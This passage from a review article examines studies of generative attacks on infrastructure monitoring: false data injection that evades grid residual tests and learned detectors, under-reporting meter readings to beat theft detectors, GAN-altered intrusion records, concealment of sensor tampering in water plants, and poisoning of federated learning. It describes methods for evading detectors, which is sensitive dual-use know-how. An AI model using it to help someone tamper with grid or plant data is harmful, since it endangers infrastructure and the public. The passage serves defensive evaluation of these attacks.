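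The residual test in this study was also unusually easy to pass. With 71 readings and 29 unknowns, the textbook value of $J$ averages 42, and a 5% false-alarm rate puts the threshold at about 58. Razzaque and Hira instead set their threshold from the simulated readings, and on the 30-bus grid it came to 330,000. Normal readings evidently fit the linear model far worse than the assumed meter errors would allow, so even attacks that fit it poorly can pass the test. This partly explains the 86.6% minimum on the 14-bus grid, where the two researchers call the threshold permissive enough to let imperfect attacks through.

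### A physics constraint that removed stealth

The 1.6% in the table comes from a generator with a physics constraint. Neural networks train more easily if every meter's readings average zero and have a similar spread, so researchers usually rescale the data first. Razzaque and Hira applied their constraint to the rescaled numbers, and converting the result back to physical units undid the consistency between meters.

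The three-meter grid shows how. The vector (0.5, 0, 0.5) obeys the rule that the first change minus the second equals the third. Suppose this vector is in rescaled units and the third meter's readings vary twice as much as the others'. Converting back doubles the third entry, and the result, (0.5, 0, 1), breaks the rule by 0.5. In general, let $\tilde a$ be a rescaled attack of the form $H\delta$, $\sigma$ the meters' standard deviations, $\mu$ their averages and $P$ the projection onto vectors of the form $H\delta$. The converted attack $a = \sigma \odot \tilde a + \mu$ then has a part that the residual test can detect:

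$$(I-P)\,a = (I-P)\,\mu + (I-P)(\sigma \odot \tilde a)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. On the 30-bus grid, the error raised the average $J$ to about 1.4 million, more than four times even that generous threshold. Five of the ten constrained generators now evaded the test only about 2% of the time, and three others managed 14%, 26% and 79%. The remaining two still passed every time. Without the constraint, a flow model passed 97% of the time and a diffusion model 91%.

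A further problem is that Razzaque and Hira's training data probably did not fit the matrix well to begin with. In an exact linear model, $(I-P)\mu$ in the first term of the equation would be close to zero, because an average of vectors of the form $H\delta$ also has that form, but they measured it as large. The poor fit would also help to explain the enormous threshold.

Projecting each attack onto the vectors $H\delta$ in physical units restored all ten generators to 100% without retraining. The same correction let random numbers pass in the *iAttackGen* experiment, so the recovery comes from the projection rather than from better generators. The projection requires the complete matrix $H$, which few attackers would have.

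On the AC grid, the constraint made every generator easier for the LSTM autoencoder to catch, although all of them still passed the residual test. The evasion rate fell from 90.8% to 52.1% for the diffusion model and from 90.7% to 23.6% for one of the flow models. The constraint came from the DC equations, which cannot describe the full AC measurements, so it left systematic errors in the current readings that the detector learned to flag.

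Razzaque and Hira also dispute earlier results for physics-constrained generators on 30-bus grids, including evasion rates above 90%. They say those studies compared normal readings in "per-unit" values, which express power as a fraction of a reference amount, with attack data in megawatts. The normal readings averaged about 0.19 and the attack data about 322, a 1,615-fold mismatch that made the detection threshold meaningless. They say the studies also measured realism against the generators' own training data. Razzaque and Hira do not name the studies at this point, so it is hard to tell which published rates are affected.

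Their results on attackers' knowledge also need care. They gave the generators between none and all of the rows of $H$, and they say in the abstract that limiting this knowledge made attacks less stealthy. But at each level they report how far the generated attacks were from the reference attacks, not whether they evaded detection. That distance was larger with the full matrix than with none of it, by a factor of up to 49. These results do not support the idea that keeping the wiring secret protects a grid.

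### An attacker who controls some of the sensors

In *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*, Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026) built a generator for an attacker who has neither $H$ nor a wiring diagram. They simulated a 300-bus grid with sensors at 87 buses. The attacker can read and alter only the compromised sensors, which number 9, 26, 52 or all 87. Readings from any untouched sensors may contradict the false ones.

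The attacker first runs a regression on the compromised sensors' past readings to estimate how power flows respond to voltage angles and sizes. The resulting matrix, $\hat K$, is a partial, learned substitute for $H$. The generator then takes current readings, recent history and random noise. It proposes a shift $u$ in the angles and voltages, together with a change $a$ to the readings that the attacker can write. During training it pays the penalty

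$$\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n_a}\,\lVert W(a - \hat K u)\rVert^2\right]$$

where the sum runs over the $n_a$ writable readings and $W$ gives more weight to those that the regression predicts well. The penalty is small when the false readings are the ones that the proposed shift would cause, according to $\hat K$. A second term in the training loss rewards readings that a critic network cannot tell from normal ones. The generator also keeps its output within the historical range. No detector takes part in the training, so the attack isn't tailored to any detector's weaknesses.

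Islam and colleagues compared this generator with seven other attacks. Two disturb readings at random, one follows the gradients of a substitute detector, and one moves reported load between buses while keeping the total constant. The other three are GANs, including the conditional GAN from Nawaz and colleagues. The ten learned detectors ranged from decision-tree methods to graph networks, which use the grid's layout. Three of the graph networks also received a measure of how well the readings satisfied the AC equations. All ten detectors had trained on labelled examples of all eight attacks, with thresholds set for 5% false alarms.

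| Sensors compromised | Mean evasion of ten learned detectors | Evasion of residual test | Misplaced load, as share of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (10%) | 82.4% | 82.5% | 16.1% |
| 26 (30%) | 87.9% | 86.8% | 19.7% |
| 52 (60%) | 88.6% | 87.9% | 22.8% |
| 87 (100%) | 78.3% | 76.7% | 30.6% |

The next-best attack, which used a substitute detector, succeeded 57% of the time on average. It depended on detectors that did not use physics. Against one graph network it succeeded 90% of the time, but only 12% once that network also received the AC consistency measure. The new generator still evaded the strongest physics-aware detector 74% of the time. Given one normal and one attacked sample, the ten detectors on average rated the attacked one as more suspicious only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

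Attacks evaded detection less often when all 87 sensors were compromised, even though no unaltered readings remained that could expose them. The false readings also distorted the estimate most at that level, and larger distortions are probably easier to detect. Islam and colleagues derive a bound on the residual in which the error from ignoring the grid's nonlinearity grows with the square of the shift in the estimate.

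In tests by Islam and colleagues, the GAN from Nawaz and colleagues evaded each learned detector at most 0.1% of the time, even with access to every sensor. It had been the best of the three in tests by Nawaz and colleagues. Its generator receives the hour but not the current readings, and the detectors had been trained on examples of its output. Islam and colleagues also had to adapt it to a grid with sensors at only some of the buses, so the result is not an exact replication.

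The last column of the table is the sum of the absolute errors in estimated demand at every bus, divided by total demand. Moving 100 MW of apparent demand from one city to another therefore counts as 200 MW of error. On average, the attack produced 4.1 GW of such errors, but they nearly cancelled out, leaving mean errors in total demand of about 15 MW in each direction. An operator who checked only the total would see almost nothing wrong. The team did not simulate what the operator would do next, so it is unknown whether the misplaced load would have led to an overloaded line or an expensive dispatch.

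Islam and colleagues rank the attacks by multiplying the misplaced load by the evasion rate. Their generator averages 18.7% on this score, and its closest rival averages 5.6%. But when all the sensors were compromised, a rival GAN scored 22.4%, close to the new generator's 23.9%. The rival GAN scored well because its false readings were so extreme, even though the learned detectors caught about 88% of its attacks. An attack can therefore score high even if most operators would notice it.

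Even in the smallest scenario, the attacker must control the equipment at nine buses, each with both a conventional remote unit and a device that measures voltage angles. The new generator does not need a wiring diagram, but it is still open to Teixeira and colleagues' objection that an intruder with so much access could do more damage.

### Meters in the customer's hands

Access is much less of an obstacle in energy theft, because the meter hangs on the thief's own wall. Li, Yang and Sun (2020), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning-based Energy Theft Detection in AMI* (the last term means advanced metering infrastructure), describe a customer who can report any consumption and wants the lowest bill that the detector $f$ will accept:

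$$\min_a \sum_i a_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(a) = \text{normal}, \quad a_i \ge 0$$

Here $a$ holds one day's 48 half-hourly readings. Physics barely constrains them, since a household can use almost any amount of power at any time. There is therefore almost no gap between feature space and problem space, and a set of readings that fools the model is an attack the customer could carry out.

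Li, Yang and Sun simulated electricity theft by altering half of 180,000 daily meter records from Irish households, collected in 2009 and 2010, according to six formulas. They trained three kinds of neural network to find the altered days. The most accurate, a recurrent network, classified 97.5% of days correctly and wrongly flagged 2.6% of normal ones. At that rate, a utility with 5,000 customers would wrongly flag about 130 of them a day.

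Their attack uses a gradient search instead of a generative model. It starts from consumption close to zero and gradually raises the readings in ways that make the electricity-theft detector more likely to accept them. In the white-box tests, detection usually fell almost to zero with reported use of around 1 kWh a day, compared with a normal average of 32 kWh. In the black-box tests, the attacker trained a substitute model on similar data. The attack evaded the simplest network nearly every time at about 1 kWh, and the other two more than 70% of the time in most settings at less than 4 kWh. A thief who simply scaled down the true readings had to report more than 20 kWh to succeed 65% of the time.

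The attacker's substitute data came from the same Irish survey and the same six theft formulas as the utility's data, which somewhat favored the attacker in these black-box tests. One standard method worked perfectly against all three networks in the white-box tests, where the attacker had full knowledge of them, but the utility's convolutional and recurrent networks caught all of its black-box attacks.

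As a defence, the researchers tried distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's probabilities to make it less sensitive to small changes in its input. This made evasion harder, especially against the two non-recurrent networks. Against the recurrent network, the thief could still succeed about 70% of the time while reporting less than 4 kWh. A simpler defence is for the utility to also meter the neighbourhood's transformer and compare that reading with the sum of its customers' reports. Under-reporting leaves a difference between the two totals even when the household's daily pattern looks plausible.

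Researchers have since used generative models for the same task. *Data Poisoning* (2024), a paper on threats to power grids, describes work by Badr and colleagues in which a GAN produced low meter readings that theft detectors missed. Customers also increasingly own batteries and solar panels, which have their own measuring equipment. In *False Data Injection Attacks on Data-Driven Algorithms in Smart Grids*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a GAN to falsify measurements from such devices and reported effects on the stability of a power system. Such attacks rely on the same easy access as energy theft, but their consequences extend beyond one customer's bill.

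### What a simulated grid can establish

A simulation can show that a check can fail by producing a single counterexample. The algebra had already provided one for the residual test, and the 300-bus experiment provides one for learned detectors, which failed even after training on examples of the attack. Engineers can act on these findings about the design of the checks, for instance by adding a sequence detector where only a residual test exists.

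Evasion rates, by contrast, depend on how normal readings vary. Razzaque and Hira had no field recordings, which utilities keep confidential for commercial reasons. Islam and colleagues used a year of actual hourly demand from PJM, a large American grid operator, but only the total. They made up how it was divided among the buses, kept the ratio of real to reactive power constant at each bus, and left the wiring unchanged all year. Such regular data make it easier both for an attacker's regression to learn the grid and for a detector to learn what normal readings look like.

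On a live grid, crews take lines out of service for maintenance, meters drift and messages arrive late. These conditions could force operators to loosen their detection thresholds, which would help an attacker, but they would also make an attacker's model trained on last month's readings less accurate. None of these experiments measures which effect is larger.

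## Experiments on network traffic and water-plant sensor data

Researchers working with network traffic and water-plant sensor data have no formula like $c = H\delta$ to check their generated attacks against. Some fix by hand the values that an attack needs to work. Others train a model on normal operation and hope that it has learned the physics. The evasion rates they report depend heavily on these choices, and sometimes on how little the detector checks.

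### IDSGAN

*IDSGAN* (Lin, Shi and Xue, 2018) introduced one of the first GANs aimed at intrusion detectors. The GAN starts from malicious connections and changes only the features that the attack does not depend on. Lin and colleagues used the NSL-KDD dataset, whose features fall into four groups: basic facts about the connection, its content (such as failed logins), statistics on connections in the previous two seconds, and statistics on the previous 100 connections. They judged that denial-of-service attacks depend on the basic facts and the two-second statistics, so for those attacks the generator could change only the content features and the 100-connection statistics.

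Training repeats four steps:

1. The generator receives a malicious record and nine random numbers. It returns an altered record in which the features that carry the attack keep their original values.
2. The target detector classifies the altered records, together with normal ones. The attacker sees only its verdicts.
3. The discriminator learns to imitate those verdicts, giving low scores to records that the detector passed and high scores to records that it flagged.
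4. The generator adjusts its output to lower the discriminator's score.

In symbols, the two networks minimise

$$L_D = \mathbb{E}_{s \in B_{\text{normal}}}[D(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{s \in B_{\text{attack}}}[D(s)], \qquad L_G = \mathbb{E}_{M,N}[D(G(M,N))]$$

where $M$ is the malicious record, $N$ the random numbers, and $B_{\text{normal}}$ and $B_{\text{attack}}$ the records that the detector classified as normal and as attacks. The discriminator supplies the gradients that a bare verdict lacks. Unlike the discriminator of an ordinary GAN, this one never learns to tell real traffic from artificial. Only the frozen features tie the output to a real attack.

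Lin and colleagues tested seven standard classifiers as targets. The classifiers detected 73–85% of the unaltered denial-of-service records and 0–1.6% of the altered ones. For attacks that gain remote access or administrator rights, detection fell from 0.6–12.7% to at most 0.7%, but it had little room to fall because the classifiers already missed at least 87% of these attacks before alteration.

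The results changed sharply when Lin and colleagues froze 12 more features, about half of those the generator had been free to change. The seven detectors then caught from 0.6% to 71% of the altered denial-of-service records. The 71% came from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares each record with similar ones in its training data. It had caught 77% of the unaltered records, so the GAN's changes barely lowered its detection rate.

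An attacker probably could not change all the unfrozen features at will. If a flood opens several hundred connections to one server within two seconds, the last 100 connections to that server all belong to the flood, so the statistics for the two-second window and for the last 100 connections have to agree. IDSGAN held one set of statistics fixed and rewrote the other. Lin and colleagues did not turn the altered records back into packets, and they call the work an "academic discussion". The evasion rates therefore apply in feature space and may not carry over to actual network traffic.

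NSL-KDD's traffic was simulated in 1998, which is another reason for caution. The dataset also has so few examples of the rarer attacks that the detectors hardly learned to recognise them.

### Hiding an attack from a plant's detector

A year before IDSGAN, Feng, Li and colleagues (2017) applied a GAN to industrial sensor data in *A Deep Learning-based Framework for Conducting Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems*. Their generator learned from intercepted signals to produce false readings that evaded an LSTM detector, which predicts the next readings from earlier ones. They tested it on data from a gas pipeline and a water treatment plant.

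Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, turned to detectors that rebuild the readings instead of predicting them. Their main target was an autoencoder trained on normal operation. At each time step it compares the $n$ readings $r_i$ with its reconstructions $v_i$:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - v_i)^2$$

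It raises an alarm when $\varepsilon$, averaged over a short window, exceeds a threshold that 99.5% of the errors in training stayed below.

In these experiments, an attacker is already tampering with pumps or valves, and the tampering is visible in the sensor readings. The attacker intercepts the readings between the PLCs and the supervisory system and replaces them before they reach the detector. Erba and colleagues compared three ways to choose the replacements.

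The replay attack sends readings recorded at the same hour on an earlier day. The white-box optimiser finds the sensor with the largest reconstruction error, tries other values from that sensor's normal range, and keeps the one that lowers the total error most. It repeats this until the detector would not raise an alarm or it reaches a limit on attempts.

The learned generator is black-box and never queries the detector. It is a second autoencoder, which the attacker trains on intercepted normal readings. During the attack, it converts abnormal readings into ones closer to normal operation. A final step rounds pump states to on or off and sets a pump's speed to zero when the pump is off. The method assumes that any detector trained on data from the same plant must have learned much the same regularities.

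Erba and colleagues used two datasets. WADI comes from a working water-distribution test plant in Singapore, with 82 sensors read every second. BATADAL comes from a simulated distribution network, with 43 variables read every 15 minutes. When the attacks were not concealed, the detector flagged 68% of the attacked time steps on WADI and 60% on BATADAL. The table shows the share it flagged when they were concealed.

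| Sensors the attacker can alter | Replay | White-box optimiser | Learned generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| WADI: all 82 | 7% | 7% | 31% |
| WADI: 30 | 89% | 7% | 45% |
| WADI: 4 | 44% | 12% | 27% |
| WADI: those on one PLC | 64% | 12% | 36% |
| BATADAL: all 43 | 0% | 14% | 14% |
| BATADAL: 20 | 93% | 22% | 38% |
| BATADAL: 4 | 68% | 35% | 49% |
| BATADAL: those on one PLC | 36% | 34% | 34% |

An attacker who controls every sensor does not need machine learning, because replaying old readings works at least as well as the other methods. When the attacker controls only some sensors, replay often makes the attack easier to detect, because yesterday's tank level contradicts today's flow and the detector flags the mismatch. The other two methods avoid this by accounting for the relations between sensors.

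Full knowledge of the detector helped considerably on WADI, where the optimiser hid far more than the learned generator. On BATADAL, the two performed equally well when the attacker controlled everything or a single PLC. The generator was much faster, taking 2 to 5 milliseconds per time step. The optimiser averaged 0.6 seconds on WADI, which left little margin within the one-second interval between readings.

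On WADI the learned generator did slightly better with four sensors than with all 82, probably because it rewrites every reading it controls, including many that already looked normal, and its small errors add up. But the choice of sensors favoured the attacker, because for each attack Erba and colleagues picked the four that each method had changed most often when it could change any of them. The single-PLC rows are closer to what an intruder might face. If the intruder can read and change only that PLC's sensors, the detector flags 45% of the time steps on WADI and 39% on BATADAL under the learned attack.

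The generator needs little training data. When it was trained on 5% of the normal recordings, the detector flagged only 22% of attacked time steps on BATADAL. For WADI, where 5% amounts to 16 hours, the paper gives 24% in one place and 50% in another, both below the original 68%. The generated readings also lowered the detection rates of two other detectors that the generator had never been tuned to. When the attacker controlled all BATADAL sensors, detection fell from 63% to 12% for an LSTM and from 67% to 18% for a convolutional network.

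Erba and colleagues then ran the detector live on the WADI plant and repeated five of the dataset's physical attacks, which lasted between one and 22 minutes. The detector caught four of the five attacks when they were not concealed and none when either concealment method was used. The researchers simulated the interception of readings and assumed that the attacker controlled every sensor. The trial shows that the calculations can keep up with a running plant, but it did not test whether an intruder could gain that access.

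### Flat lines that passed as normal

An attacker may not need a model of normal operation. In *No Need to Know Physics* (2020), Erba and Tippenhauer replaced sensor readings with crude forgeries, including a constant equal to each sensor's long-run average. They tested four published detectors that learn from data without using equations for the plant.

| What the detector examines | Attacked time steps flagged | With constant readings | With full replay |
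|---|---|---|---|
| Recent history of one level sensor | 63% | 6% | 7% |
| Rules linking sensors and actuators | 47% | 0.05% | 1.3% |
| Next value of one pressure sensor, predicted from the last 20 | 28% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Three sensors together, now and 100 steps later | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The first detector measures the distance between recent readings and the centre of the normal data, and a constant average is close to that centre. The rule-based detector looks for events, such as a valve opening, and checks that the expected changes follow, so no rule applies if nothing changes. The third detector flags readings that it predicts badly, and constant readings are easy to predict.

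All three detectors had learned something about how normal data are distributed, but they do not flag a tank whose level stays constant while pumps run. Erba and Tippenhauer point out that a human operator could spot such forgeries. The rule-based detector did no better when the attacker controlled only four of 43 sensors, flagging 1.4% of attacked time steps.

The fourth detector resisted the forgeries because it checks several sensors against each other and over time. When Erba and Tippenhauer retrained it without the later readings, a constant value evaded it. When they retrained it on a single sensor at two moments, every forgery evaded it. A version trained only on normal data was just as robust as the original, which was also trained on abnormal data, so the combination of checks seems to matter more than examples of attacks. But this detector monitored only three values from a simulator.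 It is unclear whether the same approach would work as well for a plant with dozens of noisy sensors.

Part of the comparison uses two detectors that Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild from their published descriptions. They read the first detector's threshold off a graph and could not reproduce the rule-based detector's original results on SWaT or WADI. The constant signals are still a useful check on claims about generative models, because a generator that evades a plant detector has shown little skill if a constant signal also evades it. Similarly, random numbers passed the grid's residual test after projection.

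### Generated attacks as training data

Defenders can also train detectors on artificial attacks. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) tried this with the SWaT dataset in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*. They used a gradient method, not a generative model, so their results are best treated as a baseline. The method calculates which inputs most affect a neural network's classification and adjusts them slightly until the classification changes.

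Mustafa and colleagues produced 112,480 perturbed records from the dataset's attack period and combined them with 410,400 normal records. They trained three kinds of classifier on the mixture and tested them on the original attack period. The best reached 95% accuracy, which overstates its ability to detect attacks because 88% of the test records were normal. It detected 34,060 of the 53,900 attack records, or 63%, with no false alarms. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, detected no attacks and still scored 88%.

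Mustafa and colleagues trained the classifiers on perturbed copies of 36 attacks and tested them on the originals, which they describe as previously unseen because the original records were not in the training data. This gives little idea of how the classifiers would handle a new attack. Withholding several whole attacks from training would have made a fairer test. The team also did not try new perturbations on the retrained classifiers, so it is unknown whether retraining made them harder to evade.

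Zaboli and Hong (2025), in *Generative AI for Critical Infrastructure in Smart Grids*, generated training data for GOOSE (generic object-oriented substation event) messages, the short broadcasts that protective relays and circuit breakers exchange in digital substations. Each message carries a state number, which should rise when the reported data change, and a sequence number, which should rise with each repeat. If a breaker's reported status changes but the state number does not, someone may have injected the message.

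Zaboli and Hong wrote eight rules of this kind and used them to mutate existing messages. Their method pushes numerical fields towards compliance with the protocol, towards rarer classes of attack and away from existing examples, while deliberately breaking selected rules. They compared 5,000 samples from this method with 5,000 from a conditional GAN, each set spread over 13 classes. The mutation method scored 0.877 on their measure of class balance, and the GAN scored 0.454. Applying their formula to their published class counts gives about 0.80 and 0.52, so the gap looks smaller than reported. The GAN had copied the imbalance in its training data and increased it for some classes.

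The realism scores were 0.849 for mutation and 0.718 for the GAN, both below the 0.95 that Zaboli and Hong call excellent. These scores measure how well the messages obey the eight rules. A message that completely breaks one of the two most critical rules scores at most $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007, so a real attack that did this would count as highly unrealistic. The scores do not measure how closely the data resemble what an intruder would send.

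Zaboli and Hong gave the same rules to Anthropic's Claude, a language model, which classified 97.5% of the generated data correctly, compared with 87–89% for three conventional classifiers. This advantage is hard to interpret because Claude was checking for violations of the rules that had shaped the data, and the comparison included no separate set of attacks. Claude also raised false alarms on 3.2% of normal samples, while two of the conventional classifiers raised none.

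### Could an outsider do this?

IDSGAN depends on verdicts from the detector it is meant to evade. Its training took 100 passes over the data, so an attacker would probably need millions of verdicts. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), elShehaby and Matrawy object that outsiders normally get none, because an intrusion detector reports to the security team and not to whoever sent the traffic. An intruder who could read its output could try variations until one worked, without needing elaborate mathematics.

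An outsider may not know which features the detector uses, which makes it even harder to find working packets that evade it. IDSGAN avoided this difficulty by editing feature records directly.

elShehaby and Matrawy tested the effect of retraining by building three detectors on a 2018 traffic dataset and retraining them daily on a mix of new and earlier data. They gave the attacker full access to the models' gradients. Attacks that used current gradients greatly reduced the accuracy of all three detectors. When the attacker used gradients that were one day old, every detector's accuracy returned to above 90%, though none had trained on adversarial examples.

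The recovery is striking, but it covers only two rounds of retraining, and the attacker did not try to find changes that would survive an update. Retraining daily creates a different risk, because an attacker may be able to poison the new data.

elShehaby and Matrawy themselves identify three approaches that come close to being practical. One adds random padding to packets without any feedback, although this sometimes makes the traffic easier to detect. Another infers the detector's behaviour from signs such as response times and processor load, which are unreliable and take a long time to collect. The third trains a substitute model on intercepted traffic and transfers the attack to the real detector without querying it. The study they cite for this, by Debicha and colleagues, assumed that the attacker had half of the target's training data.

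Transfer without queries looks more plausible in a water plant, where the detector's inputs are the sensor readings themselves. Getting control of the link to the supervisory system is the hard part, but an intruder who does so can write those readings directly. The learned generator of Erba and colleagues needed only normal readings from the same link, and it worked on three kinds of detector. Since it doesn't use any detector's gradients, retraining the detector daily should not make the generator less effective unless the plant itself changes, although nobody in these studies tested this.

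Attacks that no outsider could carry out can still be useful in tests. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), the same two researchers call access to a detector's gradients "highly unrealistic", but they give the attacker that access when comparing about 2,200 neural network configurations. They reason that a design that withstands this attacker should also withstand weaker ones.

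Networks with fewer layers were harder to fool, and networks that used all 123 available features were generally easier to fool than those that used a few dozen. A network with one hidden layer and 30 features still caught 99.9% of unaltered attacks, so the simpler design reduced ordinary detection very little. Operators can use this result even if they doubt that intruders will carry out gradient-based attacks.

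## Experiments on poisoned training data

A generator of poisoned data has to target a model that has not been trained yet, because the data does harm only after the model learns from it. A generator of evasive inputs, by contrast, targets a detector that is already trained.

### Two aims in one objective

Poison that looks odd may not survive the operator's data checks, and poison that looks entirely ordinary teaches the model nothing wrong. The damage alone can be written as

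$$\max_{P} \; E(w^*) \quad \text{where} \quad w^* = \arg\min_{w} \, L(T \cup P,\, w)$$

Here $T$ is the genuine training data, $P$ the poison, $L$ the training loss, $w^*$ the trained parameters, and $E(w^*)$ the trained model's error on genuine cases.

The pGAN design, from *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (2019), avoids a full training run for each candidate $P$ by training three networks together. A generator produces samples for one class, a discriminator tries to tell them from genuine members of that class, and a classifier plays the part of the target model. The generator's objective has two parts:

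$$\max_G \; \alpha\, L_D(G) + (1-\alpha)\, L_C(G)$$

The discriminator's loss $L_D$ is high when it mistakes poison for genuine data, and the classifier's loss $L_C$ is high when it misclassifies the poison. The weight $\alpha$, between zero and one, balances damage against the risk of detection. Suppose the target model sorts customers' meter records into honest and fraudulent, and the attacker can add records labelled honest. With $\alpha$ at zero, the generator might produce records that look plainly fraudulent, which a simple outlier check could remove. With $\alpha$ close to one, it would produce records like those of ordinary honest customers, which do the model little harm. At intermediate values, pGAN tends to produce samples near the boundary between the classes, where the classifier is weakest.

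The pGAN experiments used small images of handwritten digits and clothing, with poison making up as much as 40% of the training data. The poison replaced genuine samples of the same class, so the balance between classes stayed the same. The obvious alternative is label flipping, in which the attacker mislabels genuine samples. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that label flipping can do more damage than pGAN only when the defender does not screen the data.

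### How one dishonest site gets in

Few outsiders could replace 40% of a utility's training data. Federated learning gives them an easier way in, because each participant supplies data that nobody else can inspect. Sites that do not want to share customer records or scans can use it to train a common model. A server sends the current model to a selection of sites, each site trains it further on its own data, and the server averages the $B$ models it gets back:

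$$w_{\text{shared}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} w_i$$

The average has no built-in protection against extreme values. If nine sites each raise a parameter by 0.1 and a dishonest tenth site lowers it by 0.9, the parameter does not change. A reduction that large is easy to spot, so many servers look for outliers. One well-known rule, Krum, keeps the model closest to its neighbours and discards the rest. But honest sites also differ, since a rural substation and a city one have different loads, and a careful attacker can avoid detection by keeping its changes within that variation.

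In some networks, participants exchange models with their neighbours. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) reports that wrong labels at a few nodes in such a network caused errors several hops away. The researchers poisoned the nodes that had learned best on their own, but they concede that an attacker may not know which nodes these are.

### Diffusion models and vague images

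The strongest recent claims for generated poison data come from Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PCDM*. An earlier attack by some of the same researchers, VagueGAN, used a GAN to produce blurred but plausible training images. Because of mode collapse, these images were so alike that the resulting model updates were suspiciously similar. PCDM replaces the GAN with a diffusion model, whose output varies more.

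The attacker adds a random "poisoning vector" to a dishonest site's own images and trains the diffusion model on them. The model then generates new images in a few coarse steps, which leaves them noisy, and the site trains on these images with their correct labels. Sun and colleagues define the goal as reducing accuracy as much as possible while keeping each dishonest site's anomaly score below the server's threshold. But the diffusion model's training loss includes neither accuracy nor the anomaly score. The model learns only to remove noise, and the attacker balances damage against stealth by adjusting the model's settings.

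Sun and colleagues simulated 100 sites over 200 rounds, with 20 sites taking part in each round. The table shows the shared model's accuracy on four standard image collections when 30% of the sites were dishonest and the server used plain averaging.

| Images | No attack | Label flipping | VagueGAN | PCDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.7% | 98.1% | 97.5% | 97.1% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 88.0% | 85.5% | 84.8% | 84.2% |
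| Objects, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 76.3% | 72.9% | 71.9% | 71.7% |
| Objects, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 55.7% | 46.7% | 39.4% | 37.3% |

PCDM did the most damage in all four rows of the table, but by at most about two percentage points more than VagueGAN. When the sites held different mixes of classes, VagueGAN did more damage on CIFAR-100, reducing accuracy to 35.1%, compared with 37.2% for PCDM. With only 5% of sites dishonest, PCDM lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 3.6 points in the setting shown in the table.

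PCDM's main advantage is stealth. On the clothing images, Sun and colleagues tried eight methods for detecting poisoned updates, which generally worked well against label flipping but largely failed against PCDM. They also tested three averaging rules designed to tolerate dishonest participants, using a larger network.

| Averaging rule | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, 30% dishonest | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, 30% dishonest |
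|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 90.3% | 84.7% | 66.0% | 55.3% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.5% | 82.8% | 52.7% | 50.7% |
| SignGuard | 89.9% | 85.3% | 63.6% | 56.8% |
| LASA | 92.0% | 85.8% | 64.0% | 61.2% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that PCDM is a substantial threat to every defence they tested, but their results are more mixed. Multi-Krum, a variant of Krum that keeps several models, lost only 0.7 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and two on CIFAR-100. However, it was already so inaccurate without an attack that plain averaging still beat it when 30% of the sites were dishonest. LASA, which filters updates layer by layer, did much better than plain averaging on CIFAR-100 but only slightly better on CIFAR-10.

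The team also ran PCDM on photographs of vehicles, and accuracy again fell under every rule. They present this test as a realistic case for wireless networks, though it is still image classification.

### Poisoned photographs of power lines

*PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses data closer to infrastructure. One of its three datasets contains photographs of power-line faults (rust, corrosion, missing caps and birds' nests). The other two show steel surfaces and material textures. The attack tries to make the shared model misclassify one chosen class (the source) as another (the target) without changing how it classifies everything else.

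The method changes how a conditional GAN's discriminator is trained. The discriminator learns to accept source-class images with the target label and images of other classes with their correct labels, and to reject the generator's output. For its images to be accepted, the generator has to produce ones that look like the source class and carry the target label, which amounts to label flipping with newly generated images.

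On the texture data, the attack's success rose and then fell as the GAN trained for longer and its images became more realistic. Liu and colleagues explain that using nearly perfect images amounts to ordinary label flipping, which conflicts with what the model learns from honest sites.

The team simulated 20 sites, with ten in each round and 40% of them dishonest. Without defences, the shared model misclassified the source class as the target 84% of the time on average, 16 to 31 percentage points more than with three older attacks. (The abstract wrongly gives 84% as the margin over those attacks.) Overall accuracy fell by an average of 8.9 points. The team then tried one defence on each dataset.

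| Images | Defence | Success of older attacks | Success of PoiCGAN | Accuracy with no attack or defence | Accuracy under PoiCGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-line faults | FLAME | 9–13% | 56.5% | 88.4% | 86.2% |
| Steel surfaces | RLR | 25–55% | 70% | 94.4% | 77.3% |
| Textures | Krum | 10–25% | 75% | 99.2% | 87.8% |

The power-line result is striking because FLAME, which groups similar updates and adds noise to the shared model, almost stopped the older attacks but not PoiCGAN. The test was small, though, and the percentages appear to correspond to 13 of 23 test images for PoiCGAN and two or three of 23 for the others. On the steel images, accuracy fell by 17 points, which an operator would probably notice.

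The assumed 40% share of dishonest participants is also high. If 20 utilities trained a fault detector together, the attacker would need to control eight of them. Krum's mathematical guarantee requires more than 2f + 2 participants, where f is the number of dishonest ones, so ten participants are one too few if four are dishonest. Since every class in the power-line data is a fault, a successful attack would send a crew to deal with the wrong fault. Liu and colleagues did not test whether an attack could make a damaged line appear undamaged.

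Most of the evidence on poisoned data made by generative models comes from images. A photograph can be altered without regard to other photographs, whereas a false tank level has to be consistent with the flow into the tank. Attackers can also exploit the labels that come with images, but the normal operating data used to train an anomaly detector have no labels.

### Base stations that sleep at the wrong time

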